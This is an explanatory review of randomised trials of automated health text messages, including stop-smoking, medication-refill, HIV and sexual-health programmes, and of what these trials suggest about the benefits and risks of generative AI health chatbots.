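# What two decades of automated text-message health trials suggest about the risks of conversational AI

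## What are automated health messages, and how do generative agents differ from them?

An automated message programme sends health messages to people's phones on a schedule or in response to an event. Staff write the messages in advance. Health services have used such programmes since the mid-2000s to help people stop smoking, take their medicines, keep appointments and avoid infections, and researchers have tested many of them in randomised trials. A generative agent is a conversational program that composes each reply with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so nobody reads the reply before the user does. Trials of generative agents in health are still few and short. How much we can learn about these agents from the older trials depends on what the two technologies have in common.

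### A message programme, step by step

Joining an automated text-message program can take a minute. To join SmokefreeTXT, the US National Cancer Institute's free stop-smoking service, a smoker texts QUIT to a five-digit number or fills in a web form, then picks a quit date within the next two weeks, according to *User Experiences With an SMS Text Messaging Program for Smoking Cessation*. Joining a trial takes more steps. In txt2stop, a British trial of stop-smoking texts, researchers telephoned each volunteer to check eligibility and collect personal details, and the volunteer then consented by text message (Free, Knight and colleagues, 2011, *Smoking cessation support delivered via mobile phone text messaging (txt2stop)*).

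The txt2stop service had a bank of 186 core messages, plus a database of 713 from which an algorithm picked extra texts to suit the smoker, such as one worried about gaining weight. Free, Whittaker and colleagues had adapted the bank from STOMP, a New Zealand programme with more than 1,000 texts. For the pilot, described in *TXT2STOP*, they had counsellors, therapists and potential users go through those texts, and at least two focus groups of participants reviewed every one. The team changed or cut texts that people found irritating, patronising or "too American".

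Tailoring rules decide which messages each person receives. Ybarra, Holtrop and colleagues (2012), in *Design Considerations in Developing a Text Messaging Program Aimed at Smoking Cessation*, set out the rules for SMS Turkey, a six-week programme in Ankara. Staff contacted each participant two days and seven days after the quit date and asked whether they were smoking. People who were not smoking at either point moved on to messages about life as a non-smoker. People who were smoking at both points got a short run of general encouragement, because the designers thought that texts praising their progress might shame them. Each additional rule like this requires more messages. A New Zealand programme for pregnant women and new parents, with 16 versions for different languages, cultures and family roles, has a library of over 6,000 messages, according to Dobson, Whittaker and colleagues (2024),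 in *Don't Forget the Humble Text Message*.

The schedule usually follows the course of the problem. Most smokers who relapse do so within two days of quitting, so SMS Turkey began with three messages a day, rose to eight on the quit day and the day after, and tapered to one a day by the final week. Software sends the messages. In safetxt, a British sexual-health programme for people aged 16 to 24, messages went from a database to an aggregator, a company that passes texts to the phone networks, and a team member received an alert if delivery failed. Participants could also block out hours when they wanted no messages (Free, McCarthy and colleagues, 2020, *Safetxt*). Anyone could text "stop" to end the messages and still remain in the trial's follow-up, which matters when interpreting the results.

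Programmes differ most in how they handle replies. SMS Turkey's software could not receive them, because building that feature would have cost more than a pilot could justify. Other programmes recognise a few keywords. In txt2stop, participants who texted "crave" instantly got a message of distraction and support, and those who texted "lapse" got three messages urging them to carry on, but nobody could restart the programme after a failed attempt. SmokefreeTXT allows restarts and recognises "slip" and "mood" as well as "crave", according to *Predictors of Retention in an Adult Text Messaging Smoking Cessation Intervention Program*.

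Two-way messaging can also connect patients with a person. In WelTel, a Kenyan trial with people starting HIV treatment, a nurse texted "Mambo?" ("How are you?") every Monday, and patients were to answer "Sawa" (fine) or "Shida" (a problem) within two days. Van der Kop, Karanja and colleagues (2012), in *In-Depth Analysis of Patient-Clinician Cell Phone Communication*, reported 65% "Sawa", 3% "Shida" and 31% no reply. A clinician phoned both the patients who reported a problem and those who did not reply, whereas most automated programmes do not treat silence as information.

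### From the first texts to generative agents

The earliest published use of texting for health promotion seems to be a 2002 project that sent inhaler reminders to young people with asthma. Stop-smoking texts began when Anthony Rodgers, a New Zealand researcher, noticed that after a meal people reached for either their cigarettes or their phones. His team turned what counsellors say into texts of at most 160 characters, and published the STOMP trial in 2005. Dobson and colleagues, several of whom ran these trials, describe how that work led to txt2stop and then to a World Health Organization programme that adopted stop-smoking texts in 2015. England had a national service by January 2012, and more than 34,000 smokers had joined by the end of March 2013, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Smoking cessation support by text message*.

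Apps followed, along with scripted chatbots, which converse by choosing among replies that people wrote in advance. The idea is much older than the smartphone. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) starts its history with Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which picked out keywords in what a user typed and turned them into open-ended questions. Woebot, founded in 2017, is the best-known health example and is often called the first therapy chatbot. Its makers discontinued the app in 2025. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, attribute this partly to uncertainty over regulation and partly to a general preference for generative systems.

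In early 2025, a team at George Washington University enrolled 23 American smokers in BeFree, an ordinary programme of one or two scripted texts a day, and gave them a second phone number for BeFreeBot, a generative agent that ran on a late-2024 ChatGPT model. *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging* (Abroms, Wysota and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which had no control group and so cannot show whether the bot helped anyone quit. The pilot is still useful here because people trying to quit had access to both technologies on the same phone.

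### Differences that bear on risk

The clearest difference is that someone can read all the automated messages before they are sent, which isn't possible with a generative agent's replies. The longest core set of messages in safetxt had 79 texts. At 160 characters each, that is around 2,000 words, which a clinician can read in an afternoon, and recipients get exactly the wording the clinician approved. The generative agent BeFreeBot sent 328 replies to 16 people in four weeks. Staff read the replies two or three times a week, after the smokers had already seen them. Beforehand, staff could set only the bot's instructions and three reference documents, which gave them good but incomplete control. None of the replies contradicted US clinical guidelines and 324 stayed on the subject of smoking, but the bot followed its instruction to introduce itself before answering a first question with only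 7 of the 16 users.

Scripted chatbots fall between fixed automated messages and generative agents. A reviewer can read every reply in the bank but cannot foresee every user message that the software will match it to, so an unobjectionable reply may still be sent in the wrong context. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, describe a trade-off in which rule-based chatbots have constrained output but limited understanding, while those based on large language models offer more natural dialogue but content that is hard to control. Reading messages in advance can catch a wrong dose or an insulting phrase, but a trial is needed to establish how even a sensible message affects the people who receive it.

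Automated text programmes and generative agents also differ in who starts the exchange. Text programmes send messages on a schedule, whatever the recipient is doing. txt2stop, for example, sent smokers five messages a day for five weeks, then three a week for the next 26 weeks. A generative agent mostly replies when someone writes to it, and a person who starts a conversation is more likely to want something at that moment than a person who receives a scheduled message. Some chatbots also send messages first, however. BeFreeBot sent every participant a check-in after two weeks. Users of Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, either answered prompts about how they were feeling or started conversations themselves, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*.

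A message programme also has a set length, and its designers decide in advance how many messages people will receive. SMS Turkey ended after six weeks and safetxt after a year. A conversation with a generative agent has no set end. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each over about six hours, according to a summary of the trial, *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Use can also vary widely between people. In the BeFree pilot, seven of the 23 participants never texted the bot, while one sent it 96 texts.

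A text programme stores a few facts about each user, such as their quit date, their sex and whether they worry about their weight, and the software uses these as its designers specified. A generative agent takes the conversation so far as part of its input, so anything the user has typed, including a false belief or a sign of a bad mood, may shape the next reply. Whether anything carries over to the next conversation depends on the product.

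Generative agents can also sound like a caring person when no person is writing the messages. Patients in the Kenyan trial said that the weekly text gave them a feeling that "someone cares", and a nurse was in fact sending it and would ring them. BeFreeBot's designers instructed it to act like a counsellor and show empathy, and human coders found signs of empathy in most of its replies to each user. Twelve of 17 participants said they trusted its answers, and seven of 19 preferred an AI counsellor to a human one. These numbers are tiny, and the researchers recruited and paid the participants through an online marketplace, but the results suggest that many users will accept fluent sympathy from a machine.

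The last difference concerns the setting more than the software. Researchers offered txt2stop and safetxt as health interventions, with approval from an ethics committee and participants' consent, and followed up afterwards to find out what had happened. Much of the health advice that generative agents give comes from general-purpose chatbots that nobody prescribed. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a nationally representative survey from late 2025 in which 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice, most of them without telling anyone. (In an online survey of 499 adults who said they had a mental health condition, the figure was 48.7%, but the sample was not representative.) This kind of use has no enrolment, comparison group or six-month follow-up.

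### How to read a trial

Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people with asthma to receive text messages for a year and another 200 to receive usual care. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. After a year, 50 people in the message group (25%) and 40 in the usual-care group (20%) have had a serious attack.

The odds of an attack are the number of people who had one divided by the number who did not. That is 50/150, or 0.33, with messages and 40/160, or 0.25, without. Dividing the first figure by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.33. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and a value above 1 means more attacks among people who got the messages. The ratio of risks is slightly different, at 25% divided by 20%, or 1.25, and the gap between the two ratios widens as the outcome becomes more common.

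With only 90 attacks in all, chance could easily have produced a gap of this size. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 2.14. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval includes 1, which means equal odds, so the researchers would correctly report no statistically significant difference, and the trial has not shown that the messages cause attacks. But the interval also includes 2, so the trial has not ruled out that the messages double the odds of an attack.

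A hazard ratio uses the timing of events as well as the final count. It compares the two groups' rates of first attacks among people who have not yet had one. If the attacks in the example were spread evenly over the year, the monthly rate would be about 24 per thousand with messages and 19 per thousand without, a hazard ratio of roughly 1.3. Researchers tend to prefer hazard ratios when they have followed some people for longer than others.

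All of these figures come from an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used the intervention. Suppose that 50 people in the message group texted STOP early on, and that 20 of them had an attack. A per-protocol analysis, which includes only people who used the intervention as intended, would exclude all 50. That would leave 30 attacks among 150 people, or 20%, the same as in the control group. The odds ratio would fall to 1, and the apparent harm would disappear.

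The messages may have upset people whose asthma was already getting worse, causing them to leave, or people with bad asthma may have had less patience for texts. Either way, the control group still includes such people, so the two groups are no longer comparable. Per-protocol results are useful when many people never open the messages, because an intention-to-treat analysis then understates any effect, including harm, on those who read them. But the intention-to-treat result deserves more trust, and a trial can only produce it properly by following up the people who quit the messages. Some will still be impossible to reach. The txt2stop researchers estimated the missing results statistically, then repeated the analysis with every missing person counted as a smoker to see whether the result changed.

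### Whether an old failure carries over

Three questions help judge whether a problem seen with text messages is likely to recur with generative agents. Is the cause also present in generative agents? Do they strengthen or weaken it? Is there direct evidence from generative agents?

The designers of SMS Turkey worried that smokers who relapsed would keep receiving congratulations, because messages were timed from the quit date and the software could not detect a failed attempt. A generative agent that sends unprompted messages can have the same problem, though probably to a lesser degree, because it can use a passing mention of a cigarette, whereas a keyword system needs the right keyword. Abroms and colleagues checked BeFreeBot's replies for clarity, empathy, length, topic and agreement with guidelines, but none of these checks measured how it treated someone who had slipped. Generative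 agents should therefore reduce this failure, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Direct evidence, where it exists, should outweigh this kind of reasoning, since the designers of the message programmes also had plausible reasons to expect their texts to work.

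## How much good do the messages do, and does conversation add to it?

Some of the messages work, but only for a small share of recipients. The best evidence comes from txt2stop, the British stop-smoking programme. In a trial of 5,800 smokers willing to try to quit, Free and colleagues randomly assigned each to the programme or a control group. The control group got a text every two weeks about the importance of taking part in the trial, and could use any other stop-smoking help, according to *The cost-effectiveness of smoking cessation support delivered by mobile phone text messaging*. Smokers counted as successes only if they reported continuous abstinence at six months and then passed a biochemical test.

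In the txt2stop group, 268 of 2,911 people had quit (9.2%), against 124 of 2,881 in the control group (4.3%), with everyone lost to follow-up counted as a smoker. The texts roughly doubled the chance of quitting (relative risk 2.14, 95% confidence interval 1.74 to 2.63). But few smokers quit in any given attempt, so doubling the chance adds only about five people in every hundred. Without the texts, about 125 of the 2,911 would presumably have quit, so about 143 quit because of the programme. About 20 people must receive the texts for one more to quit, a figure known as the number needed to treat.

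The researchers lost touch with 176 people in the txt2stop group and 92 in the control group, so counting the missing as smokers biases the result against the texts, but the result barely changes when the missing people are left out (a relative risk of 2.20). A gain of one in 20 is worth having when texts are cheap and the audience is large. If that gain held in everyday use, about 1,700 more of the 34,000 smokers who joined England's national service in its early days would have quit.

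Cochrane, which pools the results of medical trials, reviewed stop-smoking texts and apps in 2019, covering 33,849 people. More people quit with automated texts than with minimal support, and more quit when texts were added to other help than with that help alone, according to the NHS's *Mobile phone text messaging and app‐based interventions for smoking cessation*. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this, partly because results varied between trials for reasons they could not explain. Some trials were also too small to give a clear answer. In *Large multi‐centre pilot randomized controlled trial*, which tested tailored, interactive texts for pregnant smokers in England, 11 of 203 women quit with the texts and 4 of 204 without. The odds ratio was 2.7, but its confidence interval ran from 0.93 to 9.35, so the trial could not rule out that the texts had no effect.

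Apps can do far more than texts, but the evidence for them is weaker. In 2019, Cochrane's reviewers could not tell whether apps worked. According to HealthDay (2026), a newer review found that people using an app alone were 2.85 times as likely to stay off cigarettes for six months as people with little or no support. That figure comes from four trials with 1,402 participants, and the reviewers rated its certainty as low.

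### Reminders to collect medicine

Collecting a prescription seems easier than giving up cigarettes, and the Nudge trial tested whether texts could get people to do it. In *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, Ho, Glorioso and colleagues report that they wrote to 13,444 patients of three health systems in Colorado who had high blood pressure, diabetes or another cardiovascular condition. They enrolled people who did not return an opt-out form, then monitored pharmacy records. Once a patient was at least a week late refilling a medicine, they randomly assigned that patient to one of four groups. They assigned 9,501 people in total.

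One group got a generic reminder that a refill was due. A second got a "behavioural nudge", such as a text congratulating the patient by name on past refills and urging them to do better. A third got the nudges plus a chatbot that asked what was keeping them from refilling. The fourth got usual care, with no texts from the study. Patients were texted only when a refill was late, up to five times over ten days. The texts stopped when the pharmacy recorded a refill or the patient replied "DONE".

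The study team called the third version an "AI chat bot" in a 2023 handout, the NIH Collaboratory's *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*. In the handout's sample message, patients can text 1 if their problem is transport, 2 if it is cost and 3 if it is time. The bot was a scripted chatbot that followed preprogrammed rules and sent fixed messages, so the trial provides no direct evidence about generative agents.

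Ho and colleagues used pharmacy records to estimate the proportion of days covered, which is the share of days on which a patient had the medicine available.

| Group | Days covered, first 3 months | Days covered, 12 months | Median length of first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 61.4% | 62.0% | 9 days |
| Behavioural nudge | 61.1% | 62.3% | 9 days |
| Nudge plus chatbot | 61.6% | 63.0% | 10 days |
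| Usual care | 56.2% | 60.6% | 15 days |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the three text groups were ahead of usual care at 12 months by 2.2, 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points, with p-values of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02. A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the messages did nothing, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. But three independent tests of useless treatments would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 14% of the time. Because Ho and colleagues were making three comparisons, they divided the threshold by three, to about 0.017, and all three p-values were above it.

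So the trial did not establish a benefit at 12 months, but it did not rule out a small one. Two percentage points is about one extra week of medicine a year. The trial did rule out a large benefit. The researchers had calculated that 476 patients would be enough to detect a 10-point difference, and they enrolled 20 times that many. The groups also had similar rates of emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths.

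The results look better over the first three months, when the text groups were ahead by 5.6, 4.8 and 5.2 points (all p < 0.001). The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so some caution is warranted, but chance is unlikely to explain differences this clear. Ho and colleagues suggest that the later fading may be the "intervention decay" seen in other programmes.

Their figures also fit a slightly different explanation, that the texts mostly brought refills forward. Coverage in the text groups hardly changed between the two measurements, while coverage under usual care rose by more than four points. Many people who got no texts seem to have refilled their prescriptions anyway, a little later. The text groups' lead was about five days of coverage over the first three months and about eight over the whole year. When patients were late again, their gaps were three to five days shorter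 with texts. Each round of reminders seems to have shortened the gap in coverage by a few days, without getting people to take their medicine reliably.

A much larger trial has since found a similar short-term effect. ADHERE-ASCVD, published in August 2026, enrolled 20,604 members of the health system Kaiser Permanente Northern California who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes and had been neglecting their cholesterol-lowering statins. Cardiologist Ankeet Bhatt and his team sent some of them an extra reminder by text, email or the system's patient portal. The others got only the pharmacy's routine reminders. Within 14 days, 14.4% of those sent the extra reminder had refilled their prescription, compared with 12.0% of the others, according to Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills*.

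HCPLive's *ADHERE-ASCVD* reports an adjusted difference of 2.3 percentage points, with an interval from 1.3 to 3.4. Sending a second reminder to people who had ignored the first added about the same amount (13.0% against 10.4%), and sending it through the same channel or a different one made no clear difference. By 28 days, 24.9% of people sent extra reminders had refilled their prescriptions, compared with 21.2% of those who were not.

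A gap of about two points counts as a success here but did not in Nudge, partly because ADHERE-ASCVD had more patients and its main comparison combined all three kinds of reminder, so it could measure a small effect more precisely. The outcomes also differ. ADHERE-ASCVD counted people who refilled within two weeks, while Nudge counted days of medicine over a year. About 42 people had to get a reminder for one more to refill within two weeks, and a refill does not necessarily lead to better health. epocrates' *Extra reminders help, but statin refills still lag* (2026) points out that the researchers measured whether people collected the tablets, not whether they swallowed them. Follow-up will continue for a year. Given what happened in Nudge, much of the early gain could well disappear, because a reminder has the best chance of making a difference in the first few weeks.

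Older, smaller trials had more hopeful results. *Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful* reports that in 2016 Thakkar and colleagues pooled 16 trials of texts for people with chronic diseases, with 2,742 participants in total, and found an odds ratio of 2.11 for taking medicine as prescribed. If half of patients take their medicine as prescribed without texts, that ratio means about 68% would do so with them. The two large American trials used different measures, but neither suggests a benefit nearly that large. The pooled trials averaged only 171 participants, and small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

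A 2024 Cochrane review looked at texts for people with cardiovascular disease, using evidence up to August 2023. *Digital interventions in medication adherence* reports that the review found the effect on medicine-taking very uncertain, with 10 of 18 trials showing a benefit. The article also warns of problems with blinding and selective reporting in the trials, and says any effects tend to be short-lived or to end when the messages stop.

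### A Kenyan success and two failures to repeat it

*Effects of a mobile phone short message service on antiretroviral treatment adherence* (Lester, Ritvo and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial of WelTel, the Kenyan programme of weekly "Mambo?" texts and follow-up phone calls, with 538 adults starting HIV treatment. In the text group, 62% said at both the six-month and 12-month visits that they had taken more than 95% of their tablets, compared with 50% in the control group. Blood tests at 12 months showed that treatment was suppressing the virus in 57% of the text group and 48% of the control group. On that result, 11 people would need to receive the programme for one more to have the virus suppressed, though the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 227.

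The evidence that texts helped people take their tablets is weaker than it looks, because Lester and colleagues counted anyone with missing data as a failure. Among people with complete data, the success rate was 91% in both groups. The whole difference came from how many people had complete data, which was 185 of 273 with texts and 145 of 265 without. This could still be a real benefit if the texts kept more patients in touch with the clinic. The blood tests are stronger evidence, but still borderline. Among people who had one, the virus was under control in 75% of the text group and 66% of the control group. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups at the start, the confidence interval just included no effect.

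If the texts worked by keeping patients in touch, they should have improved attendance. Two later trials tested this, and neither found an effect. *Effect of an Interactive Text-messaging Service on Patient Retention* (van der Kop, Muhula and colleagues, 2018) reported on 700 people in their first year of HIV care in Nairobi. After 12 months, 79% of those who got the weekly text were still in care, compared with 81% of those who didn't. *The effect of an interactive weekly text-messaging intervention on retention* (Nordberg, van der Kop and colleagues, 2023) reported on a trial of the service among pregnant women with HIV in western Kenya. Eighteen months after the birth, 70.2% of the text group and 68.8% of the control group were still in care.

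Nordberg and colleagues had expected only 30% of the control group to stay in care, but ordinary care had improved greatly since they planned the trial. Clinics now phoned every woman who missed an appointment and traced her in person if she had not returned after a week. Staff also used their own phones to keep in touch with women in both groups. Everyone was therefore already getting much of what WelTel offered. These trials show how a message programme's benefit can shrink when the care around it improves. They don't overturn the earlier result on viral suppression, because they had a different main outcome.

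### What the successful programmes have in common

The successes tend to involve people who already want to do what the messages ask. The txt2stop volunteers were willing to make a quit attempt and had completed a phone interview to join. Nudge enrolled people by default after they had fallen behind with their medicine. Default enrolment better shows what would happen if a health system sent texts to everyone, but it brings in many people who have no particular wish to change.

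Asking for one definite action also seems to help. In *SMS messaging to improve retention and viral suppression*, Kinuthia, Ronen and colleagues (2021) sent weekly texts on HIV treatment and motherhood to pregnant women with HIV in Kenya. The texts did not improve control of the virus, which depends on taking tablets every day for life. But women who could text back to a nurse started contraception sooner after the birth than women who got no texts (58.9% against 53.3% within six months). This finding was exploratory, though the same team had seen a similar effect in earlier trials.

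Blood sugar is harder to improve because it depends on diet and exercise as well as medicine. In *Digital messaging to support control for type 2 diabetes (StAR2D)*, 593 adults in South Africa and Malawi got four texts a week for a year, and their average blood sugar changed by about as much as that of the 593 who got usual care. Quitting smoking is also hard, but it has a start date, and programmes can concentrate their messages around that date, when most relapses happen.

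Finally, the obstacle has to be one that a message can remove. A text can remind someone who has forgotten a refill and explain how to order it, as the ADHERE-ASCVD reminders did. It can't make the medicine cheaper or provide transport to the pharmacy, even if a chatbot correctly identifies cost or transport as the problem. Sometimes patients also have little room to improve. Most of the women in Kinuthia's trial were already taking their tablets, and nearly 90% of their clinic visits were on time.

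These explanations are plausible, but they come from comparing trials in different countries, with different diseases and outcomes. None of the trials deliberately varied how motivated people were or what was stopping them, so the explanations are informed guesses.

### Do tailoring and conversation help?

The txt2stop programme tailored its messages and replied to keywords that people texted in, but we can't tell from its success whether those features mattered, because the control group got no stop-smoking texts. To find out, researchers need to compare different versions of the same programme.

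In Nudge, the plain reminder did about as well as the more elaborate versions. Ho and colleagues planned to test the versions against one another only if at least one clearly beat usual care. None did, so they made no formal comparison, but the versions' leads over usual care of 2.2, 2.0 and 2.3 points give little sign that nudges or a chatbot added anything. A smaller comparison, *Use of text messages to promote medication adherence and reduce blood pressure*, also found no clear advantage from adding reminders at dose times to general information texts.

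However, using someone's name and refill record is shallow tailoring. Messages that address a patient's own beliefs about a medicine may do better. *Digital interventions in medication adherence* describes some success with such messages, but its authors knew of no study that had directly compared tailored and generic messages for medicine-taking.

Pooled results on interactivity conflict. In Thakkar's analysis, the benefit did not depend on personalisation, two-way messaging or how often texts arrived, but Kinuthia and colleagues cite a 2019 review of phone support for HIV treatment in which interactive programmes had stronger effects. Neither comparison is very informative, because interactive programmes may differ from one-way programmes in many other ways, including how much staff time they get.

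Kinuthia's own trial is a better test, because it randomly assigned 824 women to one-way texts, two-way texts or none. Over two years, 15.6% of the women with two-way texts had at least one test showing that the virus was not under control, compared with 23.3% of those with one-way texts (relative risk 0.67, interval 0.45 to 0.99). Among the women who got no texts, the figure was 19.9%, and neither text group differed significantly from them. The gap between the two text groups is partly due to the one-way group doing slightly worse than the women who got no texts. The researchers advise caution, since this was one of many exploratory comparisons.

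"Conversation" also meant different things in these trials. The Kenyan women were writing to nurses, so any benefit may have come from access to a professional. In Nudge, patients exchanged messages with software, but the exchange was so limited that Ho and colleagues describe their messages as "unidirectional". They suggest that AI chatbots might do better by responding to what each patient needs. That is reasonable, because a generative agent can understand an answer that isn't 1, 2 or 3 and ask a follow-up question. To show that this improves health, researchers would have to compare the agent with plain texts on an outcome such as verified quitting or days covered.

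Asking users whether they like a programme doesn't show whether it works. At the end of Kinuthia's trial, 91% of women who received one-way texts and 94% of those who received two-way texts strongly agreed that they would recommend the service to a friend. More than 90% in both groups also strongly agreed that it had helped them take their HIV medicine, although neither version had measurably improved how regularly they took it.

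## When have messages or apps left people worse off?

In at least four randomised trials, people with access to a message programme, an online course, an app or a wearable device did worse on average than people without it. They did not always end up worse off than when they started. In one weight-loss trial, both groups lost weight, but the group with the extra technology lost less.

### More condoms and more infections

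The safetxt trial enrolled people aged 16 to 24 who had recently been diagnosed with or treated for chlamydia, gonorrhoea or a related inflammation. Reinfection is common at this age, and repeated infections raise the risk of lasting damage such as reduced fertility. The texts encouraged participants to use condoms, to tell their partners about the infection because they might need treatment too, and to get tested before having unprotected sex with someone new.

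*Effectiveness of a behavioural intervention delivered by text messages (safetxt)* (Free, Palmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of 6,248 people recruited through 92 British clinics. The researchers randomly assigned half to safetxt, which began with four messages a day and tapered to a few a month. The other half got a monthly text asking whether their address had changed. After a year, the researchers posted self-sampling kits to both groups and checked clinic records for infections diagnosed during that year.

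| Outcome | Safetxt | Control | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlamydia or gonorrhoea again within a year | 22.2% | 20.3% | 1.13 (0.98 to 1.31) |
| Condom at first sex with latest new partner | 54.4% | 48.7% | 1.27 (1.11 to 1.45) |
| Condom at most recent sex, after a year | 33.8% | 31.2% | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.28) |
| Sex with someone new during the year | 69.7% | 67.4% | 1.13 (1.00 to 1.28) |
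| Two or more partners during the year | 56.9% | 54.8% | 1.11 (1.00 to 1.24) |
| Partner went to a clinic for treatment | 11.7% | 13.0% | 0.88 (0.75 to 1.02) |

People who got the texts reported using condoms more, but they also had more infections. The published number needed to harm is 64, meaning one extra reinfection for every 64 people who received safetxt. The raw percentages would give about 52, so the published figure presumably reflects statistical adjustments. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from one infection prevented per 334 people to one extra infection per 24.

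The data best fit an odds ratio of 1.13, which would mean that safetxt increased the odds of infection. The interval includes 1, or no effect, so the trial did not prove that safetxt caused infections, but a ratio of 1.28 fits the data about as well as a ratio of 1. Someone who began with no opinion on whether safetxt would help or hurt could reasonably conclude that harm was about 95% likely. Someone who gave weight to the face-to-face programmes that have reduced infections with similar advice should be less sure.

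The trial is more conclusive about the lack of benefit. Free and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in reinfections from 20% to 16%, and the confidence interval rules out anything close to that. The *BMJ*, which published the trial, soon corrected the summary box in *Effectiveness of a behavioural intervention delivered by text messages (safetxt)*. The box had stated that safetxt "was not associated with a reduction" in infections, and the correction changed this to the firmer "did not reduce" without changing any numbers.

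Free and colleagues checked several other explanations for the extra infections. Texts that promote testing might lead to more infections being found, but nearly equal shares of the two groups supplied results (74.6% with safetxt and 75.0% without). The finding also held under different assumptions about the quarter of participants whose results were missing. The safetxt group began with slightly more people who had had several partners in the past year, but adjusting for this changed the result little. Adding the participants from the earlier pilot gave an odds ratio of 1.12 (interval 0.99 to 1.26).

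A per-protocol analysis of people who had read all or most of the messages gave a slightly higher odds ratio of 1.17. A real effect of the texts would produce this pattern, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, and people who read that many of the messages may differ in other ways from those who don't.

The researchers' explanation concerns the tone of the messages. Telling a partner about an infection is embarrassing, so the designers wrote texts that blamed nobody and gave examples of how other people had broken the news. Recipients said the texts made them feel less stigmatised, and some were relieved to find that they were "not the only one". Someone who feels less ashamed may find it easier to tell a partner or ask for a condom, as the designers hoped, but may also be readier to have sex with someone new. Other research has linked lower stigma to more condom use,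 more testing and more sexual partners.

This is plausible but thinly supported. The trial's questionnaires covered knowledge, attitudes to telling partners, and confidence, but not shame. Free, Palmer and colleagues acknowledge in their full report on the trial, *Behavioural intervention to reduce sexually transmitted infections in people aged 16–24 years*, that there was "little direct evidence" for the mechanism. Some participants even said they had become more cautious about whom they had sex with.

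The rise in partners also looks too small to explain the infections by itself. In every hundred people, about 2.3 more had sex with someone new and about 1.9 more had a reinfection. If new partners were the whole explanation, most of the additional people with new partners would have had to be reinfected, but only about one in five participants were reinfected over the year. However, "two or more partners" doesn't distinguish two partners from ten, and chance could have affected both differences.

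Another possible explanation is that untreated partners passed the infection back to users. Clinic records show that slightly fewer partners of safetxt users came in for treatment, even though slightly more users said they had told their partners about the infection. This difference, too, could easily be due to chance.

Free and colleagues advised against using safetxt as tested, though they thought the condom advice might be worth keeping. They also asked the World Health Organization to specify which topics and content it endorses for digital health messages. Existing guidance was based on the assumption that texting was harmless if the sender took care with privacy and sensitive subjects. The groups in the trial did not differ in car accidents or partner violence, the outcomes used to measure safety.

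### An online course for people with suicidal thoughts

The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial, or SPOT, found a statistically significant increase in self-harm. It tested an online course supported by human coaches rather than an automated message programme. But the course was meant to offer techniques from an intensive therapy cheaply, on a screen, to very large numbers of people, which is also much of the appeal of therapy chatbots.

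Dialectical behaviour therapy is a structured treatment that combines individual and group sessions. Earlier trials had found that it reduced repeated self-harm among people who volunteered for it. The SPOT course used short videos to teach four of the therapy's skills: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, "opposite action" (doing the opposite of what an emotion urges) and paced breathing. Coaches sent encouraging messages after each visit to the course and reminders to people who had not visited for a while.

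Four American health systems already asked patients to fill in a depression questionnaire at many appointments. The researchers used the answers to find adults who had thought about death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days. They randomly assigned 18,882 of these adults to three groups before contacting anyone. Staff invited one group to take the course and another to join a "care management" programme, in which staff regularly assessed suicide risk, mostly through online messages, and encouraged people to attend outpatient care. The third group continued with usual care, and the researchers never contacted them.

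*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) reports that 3.9% of people invited to the online course harmed themselves over the next 18 months, compared with 3.1% of those in usual care. That is roughly one more person for every 120 invited. The hazard ratio was 1.29, with a 97.5% interval from 1.02 to 1.64. (The interval is wider than the usual 95% because the trial made two comparisons.) Care management made no clear difference, with a hazard ratio of 1.07 and an interval from 0.84 to 1.37.

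The increase is statistically significant, but the interval only just excludes 1, so the true effect could be very small. The researchers also worried that contact with a coach might make people more willing to seek care after self-harm, or to admit that an injury was deliberate, which would put more events in the records. People have less choice about seeking care when an injury is severe, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only the self-harm that led to death or hospital admission, and the hazard ratio was 1.34. When they added injuries and poisonings that clinicians had not recorded as self-harm, it was 1.17. Both intervals included 1, but neither estimate suggests that biased recording explains the whole result.

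Most people ignored or declined the invitation. In *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021), about 39% of those invited to the course ever used it or contacted a coach, 12% were still doing so after three months, and 2% after nine. If the entire increase in self-harm occurred among those who took part, their risk would have risen by about two percentage points, compared with 0.8 points across everyone invited.

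The risk of self-harm did vary with participation. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), it was lowest among people who actively declined either programme and highest among those who started one but dropped out within three months. People who never replied, and people who stayed longer than three months, were in between.

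The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes a suggestion by Simon and colleagues that such limited help may have disappointed some patients and left them "more discouraged". Someone who finally tries the help on offer and finds that it amounts to breathing exercises might well conclude that nothing will work. The participation figures fit this idea. About 26% of those invited to the course tried it and left within three months, compared with 5% of those invited to care management, where self-harm did not clearly rise.

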